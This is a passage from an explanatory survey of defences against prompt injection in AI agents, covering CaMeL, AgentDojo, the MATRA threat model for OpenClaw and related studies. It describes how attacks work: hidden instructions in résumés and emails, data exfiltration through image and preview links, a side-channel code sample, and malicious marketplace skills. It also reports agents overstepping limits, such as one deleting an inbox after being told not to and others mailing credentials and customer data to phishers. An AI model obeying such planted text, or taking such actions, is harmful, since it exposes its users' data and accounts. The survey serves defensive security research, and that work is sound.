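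However, the assistant can no longer check its own work. If the company renamed the department last year, the original assistant might notice that it had found only half the staff and try another query. The safer one would draw a misleading chart and leave the user to spot the problem. The design also doesn't protect against a malicious user, whose question still goes straight to the model. The database's access rights and an isolated environment for the Python code have to limit what that user can do.

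A résumé screener can't use this design, because a model has to read the résumés. An applicant can add a line in tiny or white type that tells the model to rank that applicant first, or to ignore anyone who worked for a certain company. If the model reads all the résumés together, one applicant's line can affect everybody's ranking.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give each résumé to a separate copy of the model, which may return only a score or a few fixed fields, such as years of experience and highest degree. Ordinary code then ranks the applicants. An applicant who hides an instruction in a résumé can still improve their own fields but can't change anyone else's. The researchers accept this because an applicant could achieve the same with a good-looking résumé. That slightly understates the problem, since an applicant can claim ten years of experience in a hidden line and only four in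 the visible text, which an interviewer might check.

The recruiter no longer gets free-form summaries of the best candidates. A second planning model can partly make up for this by writing a sentence with blanks, such as "X has Y more years of experience than the others", and software fills in the blanks from the extracted fields.

The database assistant follows the plan-then-execute pattern and the résumé screener the map-reduce pattern, two of six in the paper:

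- **Action-selector:** the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results.
- **Plan-then-execute:** the model commits to a list of actions before it reads anything untrusted.
- **Map-reduce:** isolated models each read one document and return a tightly restricted answer, which another component combines.
- **Dual LLM:** one model plans and uses tools, and a second model without tools reads the untrusted text.
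- **Code-then-execute:** the planning model writes a complete program, which may call the second model.
- **Context-minimization:** the system deletes the user's words from the model's input before the model writes its reply, which helps against malicious users.

The paper's other eight applications are:

| Application | Threat | Safest or most practical design | Lost function |
|---|---|---|---|
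| File assistant | A file's text or name triggers harmful commands | One isolated model per file, answering yes or no or naming a category | Jobs that don't split up by file |
| Email and calendar assistant | A message makes it leak, send or delete mail | Fixed plan, with a second model reading the mail | Little, but an attacker can still alter a reply's wording |
| Customer service chatbot | A prompt makes it leak customer data or embarrass the company | List of permitted requests | Requests nobody foresaw |
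| Booking assistant | A hotel's description tells it to book the expensive suite | Fixed plan, with a second model rating hotels | Changes of plan based on what it reads |
| Product recommender | A review tells it to promote a rival product | Separate scoring of each review in fixed categories | Points outside the categories |
| Medication chatbot | A user obtains statements that break drug-advertising or medical rules | Display of relevant leaflet passages only | Flexible answers |
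| Diagnosis chatbot | A patient manipulates the answer given on a doctor's behalf | Symptoms in a rigid format, without the patient's words | Replies to what the patient actually wrote |
| Coding agent | Outside documentation leads to malicious packages or leaks | Second model reduces documentation to a strict technical format | Explanations and examples |

These are design exercises, so they have no measured attack rates. Several of them consider user confirmation, which usually works poorly. Few people can judge whether a shell command is safe, and a hijacked coding agent doesn't need to ask permission to install a malicious package. It can write code that depends on the package and leave the developer to install it.

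### One request through CaMeL

An email assistant has to handle a far wider range of requests than a résumé screener. The main attempt to apply these patterns to such an assistant is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023).

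In Willison's version, the planning model refers only by name to what the reading model extracts from untrusted text. It can tell the software to display "$email-summary-1" without seeing the summary. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a weakness that the CaMeL paper identified in this design. For example, a user might ask the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and say that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Someone who can edit the notes can fool the reading model into returning the attacker's address, so the assistant follows the original plan but sends the document to the wrong person.

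CaMeL adds a record of where each value came from and who may see it. The request passes through these steps:

1. The planning model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, which might look like this:

```
notes    = find_file("latest meeting notes")
address  = read(notes, "Bob's address", form=Email)
title    = read(notes, "document Bob wants", form=Text)
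document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attach=document)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the notes and labels them as untrusted, since other people can edit them. The label also lists who may read them, say the user, Bob and Carol.
3. The reading model, which has no tools, extracts the address. The interpreter accepts only something in the form of an email address and gives it the same label as the notes.
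4. The reading model extracts the document's title, which also inherits the label.
5. The interpreter fetches the document. Its label combines those of the stored file and the title that led to it.
6. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the labels on the address and the document against a policy for that tool. If the check fails, it blocks the email or asks the user.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the usual rules for combining labels, which come from an older field called information-flow control. If a value z derives from x and y, then z is trusted only if both x and y are, and

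readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If the user, Bob and Dana may all read the stored document, only the user and Bob may read the copy the program fetched using the notes.

They also describe two policies that cover most tools. A "trusted action" policy allows a call only if the decision to make it, and any argument that matters, came from trusted data. A "permitted flow" policy allows data to leave only if every recipient may read it. Bob's address fails the first policy because it came from the notes, but passes the second because Bob may read the document. An attacker's address would fail both. An assistant that sends any email satisfying either policy would therefore send the document to Bob without asking the user, but would not do the same for the attacker.

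An attacker can still change the title in the notes. If the new title belongs to a document that Bob may not read, the check fails. But if it belongs to an outdated price list that Bob may read, the check passes and he receives the wrong document.

The design may also improve privacy. The reading model has the easier job, so a small model on the user's own computer could do it. The company that runs the planning model would then see the request but none of the user's files.

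### AgentDojo and the cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo, the source of many of the static results for other defences, is also the usual test for this kind of design. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, simulated an office suite, a chat service, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 ordinary tasks for a user to request. Each environment also has several goals for an attacker, such as sending the user's money to the attacker's account. The suite combines every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment:

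40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases.

A later version has 14 attacker goals in the office suite instead of 6, which raises the total to 949.

The attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as in an email or a file. After each run, a short program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the user's task was completed and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues report the share of tasks completed without an attack, the share completed during one, and the attack success rate.

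A low attack success rate can also mean that the model is too weak to do what the attacker wants. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that AgentDojo therefore also runs the attacker's goals as ordinary requests, to see whether the model can achieve them.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) compared CaMeL with undefended agents on five models. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran all 949 cases. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 36.1% to 0.5% with GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-5.5, no attack succeeded even without a defence. This is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is safe, since nobody had adapted the attacks to it.

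On a separate set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger models are presumably better at writing a correct program before seeing any of the data.

Those tests left out the label policies, which have a further drawback. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with and without the policies. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole original suite.

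| Rerun of CaMeL | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, GPT-5.2, policies off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| Banking, GPT-5.2, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Full suite, adapted by the *SecureClaw* team | 29 of 97 | 0 of 629 |

The *SecureClaw* team's own system completed 59 of the 97 tasks. A rival team's adaptation may understate CaMeL's performance, and Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give its original completion rate as 67%. But *AutoDojo* also found that CaMeL lowers task completion. It tested ten defences with adaptive attacks and found that CaMeL was the most effective overall but reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of the five models.

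Garby and colleagues also sorted the banking cases by what the attack needed. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that would never appear in a sensible program for the user's request. Writing the program first should defeat these attacks without any labels. The labels are there for the other 47, where the program already contained the necessary action, such as a payment, and the attacker only had to change its details.

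With the policies off, two attacks from the supposedly easy group succeeded. The user had asked the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for every available tool, and the file's contents determined which branches ran. Although the program was based only on the trusted request, it gave the attacker as much freedom as an undefended assistant would.

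Requests that leave the choice of action to outside text are a problem for every kind of defence. *AutoDojo* calls these requests "action-open" and gives the example of a user asking the assistant to do everything on a webpage's to-do list. On an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, the standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of such tasks, compared with 43% to 64% of more specific ones. CaMeL can protect a user who makes such a request mainly by refusing to carry it out.

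Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison between defended and undefended assistants exaggerates how much label-based defences reduce an assistant's usefulness. It counts a task as failed whenever the defended assistant would need a person's approval, but it lets the undefended assistant do anything without approval. In practice, products such as GitHub Copilot Chat ask the user before most actions that change something. Kolluri and colleagues propose measuring the share of tasks an assistant completes with at most k approvals. A defended assistant that fails many tasks at k = 0 may still need fewer approvals than one that asks about every action.

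### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL's claim is absolute, unlike the success rates for trained models. Even if an attacker controls any text the tools return, the assistant makes only the calls its program allows, and each call complies with the policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the first property "control-flow integrity". Untrusted text may determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new one. Rewording the text doesn't help the attacker, so an adaptive search can optimise only the values that pass through the program.

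The claim holds only if the user's request, the planning model, the tools and their descriptions, the interpreter, the labels and the policies are all trustworthy. Tallam and Miller point out that a user can be tricked into pasting an attacker's text into the request. The planning model would then read that text as an instruction from the user.

There is no mathematical proof that CaMeL's interpreter tracks labels correctly, and Garby and colleagues found that it sometimes did not. For instance, when a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, the interpreter treated the result as trusted. Developers can fix that bug, but a benchmark is unlikely to reveal every bug of this kind.

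The guarantee does not cover every harm, even if the software is perfect. If the user asks for a summary of an email, the reading model can still follow an instruction in the email and write a false summary. The program correctly shows that summary to the user, who may then call a phone number in it or pay the wrong person. Tallam and Miller suggest scanning the assistant's output for suspicious text, which brings back a filter that attackers can try to fool.

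A related case arises when the user delegates a decision to a document. One AgentDojo task asks the assistant to pay a bill stored in a file. If an attacker replaces the bill with another, the assistant follows the user's request and pays the attacker. Garby and colleagues report that four separately built systems had trouble with the same few cases, including this one. Labels record where the bill came from but not whether it is genuine, so they can stop the payment only by forbidding all payments based on untrusted files.

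Information can also leak through side channels, meaning signals other than the data itself. Garby and colleagues describe one involving a secret bank balance, which works roughly like this:

```
rich = True
flag = True
if balance > 10000: flag = False
if flag: rich = False
if rich: send_email(to=outsider, text="hello")
```

If the balance is above 10,000, the third line changes `flag`, which the interpreter then labels as secret. The fourth line does nothing, so `rich` keeps its public label and the email goes out. Otherwise, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out. The outsider learns whether the balance exceeds 10,000, even though no value labelled as secret reaches the email tool. An injection can't insert these lines into CaMeL's program, so the attacker would need the user to paste them or the planning model to write something similar by accident.

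Another leak, which doesn't depend on such an odd program, comes from retries. When a program fails, CaMeL asks the planning model to try again, but label tracking doesn't cover this retry loop. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt may depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no answer about the secret. Fourteen such answers are enough to identify a four-digit PIN. Tallam and Miller add that the number of times a program contacts a website, or how long it takes, can reveal a secret in the same way.

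Finally, people have to write the policies and keep them up to date. A company with hundreds of tools needs hundreds of rules, and a rule that trusts every address in the company directory relies on the directory being accurate. Strict rules also produce more approval requests, which users may stop reading. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies.

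### A filter that leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks

A much simpler defence in ordinary code also achieved a perfect score in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026), which tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. Most of the researchers work at Swept AI, which sells such testing.

The target was a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the model's built-in safety filters switched off. Its hidden instructions contained three secrets: an authentication token, a database ID and an escalation code. The attacker could only chat with it as a user, so these were direct attacks rather than indirect injections. A second copy of Gemini wrote ten attacks per round, scored the replies and built on the best attempts. These attempts revealed, for instance, that the chatbot refused to discuss its "system prompt" but would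 list its "prompt instructions".

Five configurations each relied on a single defence other than the output filter, and all five eventually failed. Screening the user's input failed after 39 rounds, and security rules in the prompt failed after 49. Repeating those rules at the end of the prompt lasted longest, at 277 rounds. Its worst leak in the first 25 rounds scored only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a short test would have made it look strong.

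The output filter blocked any reply that contained a piece of the hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues ran the filter three times alone and three times with all the other defences, and no attack leaked anything. They give the total as 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.

The score is less impressive than it looks, because the filter and the test both checked for exact matches with the hidden text. The filter therefore blocked almost exactly what the test would have counted as a leak. If the chatbot had spelled out the token letter by letter or encoded it, the filter would have let it through and the test would have recorded no leak. The attacker also chose its best attempts by their leak scores, which were always zero here, so it had little to learn from. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching misses paraphrased and encoded secrets.

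Judging by their own figures, the other defences also appear to have worked better together than the headline implies. With everything except the output filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst score was 0.10. Each complete secret adds 0.30 to the score, so none of the 23 leaks contained one.

The filter's goal is also much narrower than CaMeL's. The filter protects a short list of known strings, which a program can search for. This method would not work for harmful emails or payments, which nobody can fully list in advance, or for private facts in a user's inbox, which have no fixed wording. Even for secrets that are known strings, the paper also recommends a better option, which is to keep them out of the prompt and have separate software use them when needed.

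### Successors to CaMeL

CaMeL protects a single assistant, but many newer systems divide the work among several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped design CaMeL, showed that its guarantee can fail in such a system even if every agent uses CaMeL. In their example, a user asks the system to send Julie a Slack message summarising the job applicants. One agent reads the applicant database, another sends messages, and a third coordinates them. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outsider.

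The first agent and the coordinator correctly treat the planted text as untrusted data. The coordinator then puts the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model reads the planted instruction and adds the email to its program.

Their successor, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction, which the planning model sees, and data from tools, which the model can refer to by name but cannot see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded in 949 cases on any of the five models. The change reduced the share of professional tasks completed by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

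To address the missing proof, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language in which every value carries a label, and used the proof checker Lean to prove that its interpreter tracks those labels soundly. Their agent, Randori, first runs its program in a simulation, where errors can't reveal real data. It can also endorse an untrusted value in advance, such as the amount on a bill the user has asked it to pay.

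With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs with its checks on, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. The runs covered only 16 different tasks, so the margins of error are wide and overlap. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both by replacing the contents of a payment file. The proof still holds in those two cases, because the agent had endorsed the file.

Microsoft researchers have tried to reduce the number of approvals. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes their earlier system, FIDES, which hides untrusted data from the planning model but lets the model look at it if necessary. Once the model has looked, the assistant needs approval for any consequential action. Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, tells the planning model about the labels and policies so that the model can plan around them.

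Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user endorses the email once instead of approving ten actions. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals. Users may read requests more carefully when there are fewer of them, but each answer matters more, because a user who endorses the email without noticing that an attacker added an eleventh item also approves that item.

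## OpenClaw in a small software business

CaMeL's designers could build an assistant around their own security rules, but most people who use an agent install one that somebody else built, and can choose only its settings, permissions and connections. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent of this kind. Its owner sends it requests through a messaging app, and it can run commands on the owner's computer, browse the web, edit files and remember earlier conversations. It appeared in late 2025. By late February 2026 it had over 200,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents*).

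*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) presents a threat model for one invented but plausible OpenClaw user. The method starts from the harms a business fears and works back to how they could happen.

### One developer and a live database

The user is a developer who runs an online booking service alone. They send OpenClaw instructions over Telegram, such as asking it to check the latest sign-ups. A community-written plugin lets it read and answer customer support emails. The agent queries the live customer database by running shell commands. The website, the payment software and the reporting dashboard also depend on this database. The agent's workspace holds the source code and a file containing the database password and the keys to outside services.

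MATRA starts with a data-flow diagram of the programs, data stores, outsiders and the trust boundaries between them. In the OpenClaw diagram, a program called the gateway carries messages between the apps, the model and the tools, and runs directly on the developer's workstation. OpenClaw can run shell commands and file tools in an isolated container (sandboxing), but the gateway stays outside the container.

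From the diagram, Van hamme and colleagues identify seven assets. In the second stage, the business owner rates how badly it would hurt if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The result is nine scenarios:

| Asset | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Keys to outside services | An attacker steals them |
| Messaging accounts | The agent sends unauthorised messages |
| Workspace files | Source code or passwords leak |
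| Conversation history and memory | An attacker plants false long-term memories |
| The agent software | A changed setting weakens its defences |
| Customer database | Records leak, records become corrupted, or heavy queries take the service down |
| Customers | The agent sends them phishing messages |

The researchers rate eight of the nine scenarios as High impact, meaning a major disruption or loss from which recovery is slow or impossible, and the ninth, the poisoned memory, as Moderate. The ranking of the scenarios therefore depends almost entirely on how likely each one is.

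Four threat sources could cause these harms. A malicious customer has little technical capability but a legitimate way in, because the agent is supposed to read support emails. A competitor has moderate capability and wants the customer database or the source code. An opportunistic outsider plants instructions on webpages and waits for an agent to read them. The fourth source is an accident, where the model makes a mistake and the agent acts on it without asking anyone. The method's catalogue also includes nation-states, but analysts drop any source that lacks a credible motive or a route to the system.

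The third stage is to draw an attack tree for each scenario, with two objectives that the attacker must achieve. The first is to get the model to follow the attacker's instructions. The second depends on the scenario: to steal data, the attacker must get it out, and to corrupt data, the attacker must make the agent change something.

### The theft of customer records in numbers

Van hamme and colleagues work through one data theft in detail. A malicious customer sends a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment, for example in invisible characters. The agent reads the email, looks up other customers' records and sends them out, all in a single turn. It could send them with a shell command or by email. It could also put them in a web address in its Telegram reply, either for an image, which the app fetches automatically, or for an ordinary link, which the developer would have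 to click.

The fourth stage scores each route in two steps. The first compares the attacker's capability with the skill the route needs. For an attacker with low capability, the fit is High if the route needs little skill, Moderate if it needs moderate skill and Low if it needs a lot. The second step combines the fit with the chance that the route still works despite the defences in place:

| Fit | Low chance of working | Moderate chance | High chance |
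|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

The easiest route counts within each objective, and the harder of the two objectives then sets the likelihood. With Low, Moderate and High as 1, 2 and 3,

risk = min(easiest way to steer the model, easiest way to get data out) × impact.

The paper gives this theft a risk of 9 by default, 9 with a container that has no network, and 3 once the developer also restricts outgoing email and cleans the links in the agent's replies. The lookup tables reproduce all three numbers only if the attacker's fit for the email and image routes is Moderate. On that assumption, the calculation is:

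| | Default | Container | Container, restricted email, cleaned links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering the model by email | High | High | High |
| Data out by shell command | High | Low | Low |
| Data out by email | High | High | Low |
| Data out in an image address | High | High | Low |
| Data out in a link that needs a click | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Harder of the two objectives | 3 | 3 | 1 |
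| Risk, with an impact of 3 | **9** | **9** | **3** |

The container alone does not prevent the theft because it blocks only the shell command. The thief can still use the email tool or the Telegram reply, which both run through the gateway, outside the container. Under MATRA, analysts also consider the total number of open routes, which the container reduces.

The 9 with a container, however, depends on Van hamme and colleagues' assumption that the database stays reachable, since the agent is useless without it. According to *Sandboxing*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, containers have no network access by default. The agent reaches the database by running a command inside the container, so that command would fail if the database were on another machine. The thief would get nothing, but the agent couldn't look up a booking for the developer either. The developer would then have to open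 a connection only to the database, because with wider access the shell command could send data out again.

A developer might also believe there is a container when there is none. Sandboxing is off by default according to its documentation page, but another page, OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, lists the container as the default. The short example for turning sandboxing on uses a mode that leaves the main chat session running directly on the workstation.

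### Whether the defences earn a 3

The score of 3 is less well supported than the score of 9. It depends on getting data out taking moderate skill, yet Van hamme and colleagues say that this attacker needs only enough sophistication to write a convincing message containing instructions. If the skill needed is low, the customer's fit is High. The second table then gives Moderate even when the defences leave only a Low chance of success, and the risk is 2 × 3 = 6. A more capable competitor would also have a High fit for a route that takes moderate skill, so the same defences leave that risk at 6 too.

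Restricting the recipients of outgoing email has a more practical problem in this deployment, because the attacker is a customer and the agent's job includes answering customers. If the list of permitted recipients includes all customers, the agent can send the stolen records to the attacker in its reply to the support request, so the email route stays High and the risk stays at 9. Leaving customers off the list would stop the agent from doing customer support, which is a large loss of utility. A database account that shows the agent only the records of the customer who wrote in would be a better defence against this attacker. The developer could also approve each reply.

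The third defence removes or rewrites links that contain encoded data. Attackers can adapt to this filter, as they can to others, for example by having the agent spell out the data in ordinary words. The paper rates the attack's remaining chance of success as Low but does not test any such filter.

A score of 3 is also the lowest this scenario can get, because the scale has no value below Low, and Low likelihood times High impact is 3. A developer who added five more defences would get the same score, so the method can't show whether the extra ones were worth adding.

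### A mistaken update with no attacker

Suppose the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the unpaid condition, so the command cancels every booking older than 90 days. Customers receive cancellation notices, the payment software tries to refund completed transactions, and the dashboard shows the wrong revenue.

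This tree also has two conditions that must both hold. The model has to produce a harmful command, and the agent needs permission to carry it out. Van hamme and colleagues rate the first as Moderate and the second as High, so the overall likelihood is Moderate and the risk is 2 × 3 = 6. No defence in the analysis makes the model less likely to err, but the developer can give the agent a read-only database role, which lets it see records but not change them. This reduces the second condition to Low and the risk to 1 × 3 = 3.

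The lookup table would turn a Moderate chance of error with no defence against it into High, which would make the default risk 9. The researchers sensibly override it here because a mistake can't do harm more often than it occurs. Their earlier matrix rates accidental damage to database records as only Moderate impact, but the scenario uses High because it takes the highest rating from any threat source, in this case a malicious attacker. If the accident were scored with its own impact rating, the read-only role would still reduce the risk, from 4 to 2.

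The role also prevents the agent from cancelling bookings that really are unpaid, and the score doesn't account for this. Van hamme and colleagues suggest an alternative in which the agent prepares the change and a person confirms it before the database makes it permanent. A developer who expects 60 cancellations and sees 4,000 will probably not confirm the change. The developer would also have to remove the full-access password from the agent's workspace, because an agent whose update fails could otherwise find it and use it to try again.

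The container doesn't help here because the agent needs to reach the database to do its work. It also doesn't help when a competitor plants an instruction on a webpage for the agent to pair every booking with every other one. With 100,000 bookings, that query produces 10 billion rows and can take the service down for every customer. A time limit on queries would stop it, so the paper lowers the risk score from 9 to 3. But the lookup tables give a 3 for a competitor of moderate capability only if writing the query takes a high level of skill. The query is one line long, so 6 seems a fairer score.

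A real incident supports the decision to treat accidents as a threat source. An OpenClaw agent deleted a user's entire inbox after being told not to delete any emails. According to Ying and colleagues, the agent was processing so much email that the software compressed the earlier part of the conversation, and the instruction was lost. MATRA's example involves a badly written command instead, but the design lesson is similar. Because text in a conversation can drop out of the model's input, it is safer to enforce the limit through the mail account's permissions, which would have blocked every deletion.

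### Flaws in the defences themselves

MATRA acknowledges that its scores are expert judgements on a three-point scale, and suggests that data from attack tests or operating logs could improve them. OpenClaw's record in 2026 provides some of this data, starting with evidence about the assumption that a defence works once somebody has switched it on.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April. Thirty-nine concerned the container's boundary, and another 77 concerned the allow-list, which is meant to let the agent run only approved shell commands.

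The allow-list checked the text of each command, but there are many ways to write the same command. Some programs contain dozens of others, so approving one of these programs approves everything inside it. Many tools also accept shortened options, so a filter that looks for `--compress-program` can miss `--compress-prog`, which means the same thing. Each fix blocked one spelling, and researchers found more. Limits on what an account can do are more reliable because they don't depend on recognising the command.

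The two largest groups of advisories concerned the gateway (121) and the connections to messaging apps (119). Many of the messaging advisories arose because the software identified trusted senders by details that users of those apps can change, so an outsider could impersonate a trusted sender.

Only 11 advisories concerned the text that the model reads, where prompt injections arrive. This low count doesn't mean that injection is rare, because OpenClaw treats injection as out of scope for vulnerability reports unless it also breaks another boundary. The counts depend on what researchers looked for and what the project accepted, so they can't replace MATRA's likelihoods. But they do show that a container or an allow-list deserves a worse rating than "blocked".

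Flaws can also combine. Suwansathit and colleagues found three advisories, each rated moderate or high, that together let an attacker get from one of the model's tool calls to running code on the workstation without logging in. Van hamme and colleagues warn that their method may underestimate the risk in cases like this, where several moderate paths interact.

They also assume in their trees that an attacker has to manipulate the model first, which wasn't necessary with the vulnerability CVE-2026-25253. Ying and colleagues describe how clicking a crafted link sent the victim's login token for OpenClaw's gateway to the attacker, who could then run any command on the victim's machine. Restricting email recipients and cleaning the agent's replies would have made no difference, since the attacker could bypass the agent.

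Another difficulty is that MATRA scores its scenarios separately, including weakened security settings and stolen customer records. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, found that an attacker who had compromised OpenClaw could change its settings to turn off user confirmation and leave the container. An attacker could therefore weaken the settings in order to steal the records, so the score for theft with a container holds only if the agent cannot change the container's settings. MITRE also describes a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer in which an injection on a webpage got the agent to run a script. The script added lasting instructions to the agent's future prompts, which let the attacker keep sending it commands.

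### The missing author of add-ons

None of MATRA's four threat sources writes software for OpenClaw, although the general catalogue MATRA draws on includes suppliers. The developer in the case study depends on a supplier, because the email connection is a community plugin.

OpenClaw users can also download skills, which are add-ons containing instructions and sometimes code, from a public marketplace called ClawHub. The agent loads a skill's instructions at the start of a session and trusts them as if the agent's owner had written them, so an attacker who publishes a skill doesn't need to trick the model into accepting its instructions. In one case Suwansathit and colleagues examined, a malicious skill delivered malware in two stages through its instructions alone, bypassing the system that checks shell commands.

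OpenClaw's own threat model rates malicious skills as a more serious threat than MATRA does, placing them in the top priority group as highly likely and critical in impact. ClawHub requires publishers to have a GitHub account at least 14 days old, scans skills for suspicious patterns and has a language model review them. But according to the same document, new kinds of disguise can get past the pattern scan, and installed skills run with the agent's own privileges.

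Such malware targets the assets on MATRA's list. Trellix, a security company, describes a program called NovaStealer that searches for password files like the one in the developer's workspace, along with cryptocurrency wallets and a file that records the agent's activity. If the threat model included a malicious supplier, the developer would need to review each add-on before installing it and keep the database password where add-ons can't read it.

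### Tests on running agents

In *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), the security company Varonis tried a much simpler attack than hidden text. It gave an OpenClaw agent a Gmail inbox filled with invented business data and sent it ordinary phishing emails. It ran each test with plain productivity instructions and again with added instructions to beware of phishing and verify senders.

In the first test, someone writing from an outside Gmail address claimed to be the team lead, "Dan", and to need access to a test system during an emergency. The agent found the cloud keys, database passwords and server logins in the mailbox and sent them to that person. In the second, somebody working from home asked for the week's customer export, and the agent emailed the details of 247 companies. It failed both tests with and without the safety instructions.

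The agent did better against more technical tricks. It stopped before granting access to a malicious app posing as a timesheet service, because it had inspected where the login request led. It also refused a fake gift card immediately when it had the safety instructions, but without them it visited the page and entered made-up credentials before recognising the scam.

Varonis doesn't say how many times it ran each test, so its results show that these thefts can happen but not how often. The company sells security products, and the models it used, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no longer the newest. Still, the customer export is very close to MATRA's scenario, and the attacker needed no skill beyond writing a polite email. This favours a High fit, which would make the risk after the defences 6 instead of the paper's 3.

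Varonis recommends that a person approve before the agent writes to a new address. This would have stopped both thefts, but not a thief who was already a customer and had written before. Varonis also recommends limiting what the agent can read according to who triggered the task. That would cover this case too, because the agent would never open the whole customer list for a request from an outside email address.

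A second experiment corrects one of MATRA's ratings. The paper assumes that a plain link in a Telegram message leaks data only if the developer clicks it. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* shows that no click is necessary in OpenClaw's default setup, because Telegram fetches the page to build a preview and sends the data along with the request. The risk score stays at 9 because the image route was already rated High. But if a developer cleaned only image addresses, data could leak just as easily through plain links. One line in OpenClaw's settings turns off link previews, and a plain link then leaks data only if the developer clicks it.

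### Six agents and fourteen routes

MATRA covers a single agent, and Van hamme and colleagues say it may need extending to systems in which several agents pass messages to one another. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured attack success rates on such a system, which uses six agents to analyse financial documents. One agent coordinates the work, and the others retrieve documents, run code, analyse results, check compliance and write the output.

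The attacker controls some of the content that the agents read but none of the agents. Paul and Nandy list 14 routes and tried 50 attack texts on each. They counted a success when an agent did something outside its permitted role:

| Kind of route | Routes | Success with prompt rules only | Success with all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | 3 | 19% | 3.8% |
| Documents and tool results | 4 | 43% | 4.6% |
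| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the coordinator | 3 | 28% | 3.4% |

The paper gives overall rates of 31.2% and 4.2%. Weighting each group by its number of routes yields 31.2% for the first column but 3.2% for the second. The discrepancy makes little difference to the conclusion, and the published figure is the less favourable of the two.

All four defences work outside the prompt. Each agent signs its messages and attaches a record of where their contents came from. A checking program inspects everything that enters or leaves an agent. Access tokens limit each agent to the tools its role requires. A monitor looks for unusual patterns of communication. In the test, the tool restriction stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. Like the read-only database role, it works even when an agent is fully hijacked, because the agent still lacks the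 permission.

Signatures are a stranger choice, because a signature alone proves only who sent a message. An agent that has been fooled signs the harmful message with its own valid key. The attack on a team of CaMeL agents spread this way, through a legitimate message from an honest agent. Paul and Nandy credit signing, together with the record of origins, with cutting the success rate of attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%, because, they argue, an injection can't forge a signature. The record of origins could help if the receiving agent used it to refuse instructions derived from outside text.

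A proper test of the four new defences would use attacks adapted to them, but these attacks were adapted only to the safety rules in the agents' prompts. Two researchers wrote the first texts, expanded them with templates and rewrote the failures until they got past those rules. They then used the same fixed set against the new defences. The 31.2% therefore comes from attacks refined against the system being tested, while the 4.2% comes from a static test. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better, though they expect signatures and access limits to make adapting harder.

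The defences add 225 milliseconds to a job that takes 4.8 seconds, which few people would notice. False alarms could matter more, because the checking program wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless material and a typical job involves 15 messages. If that rate applies independently to each message, about 30% of jobs will have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.977¹⁵).

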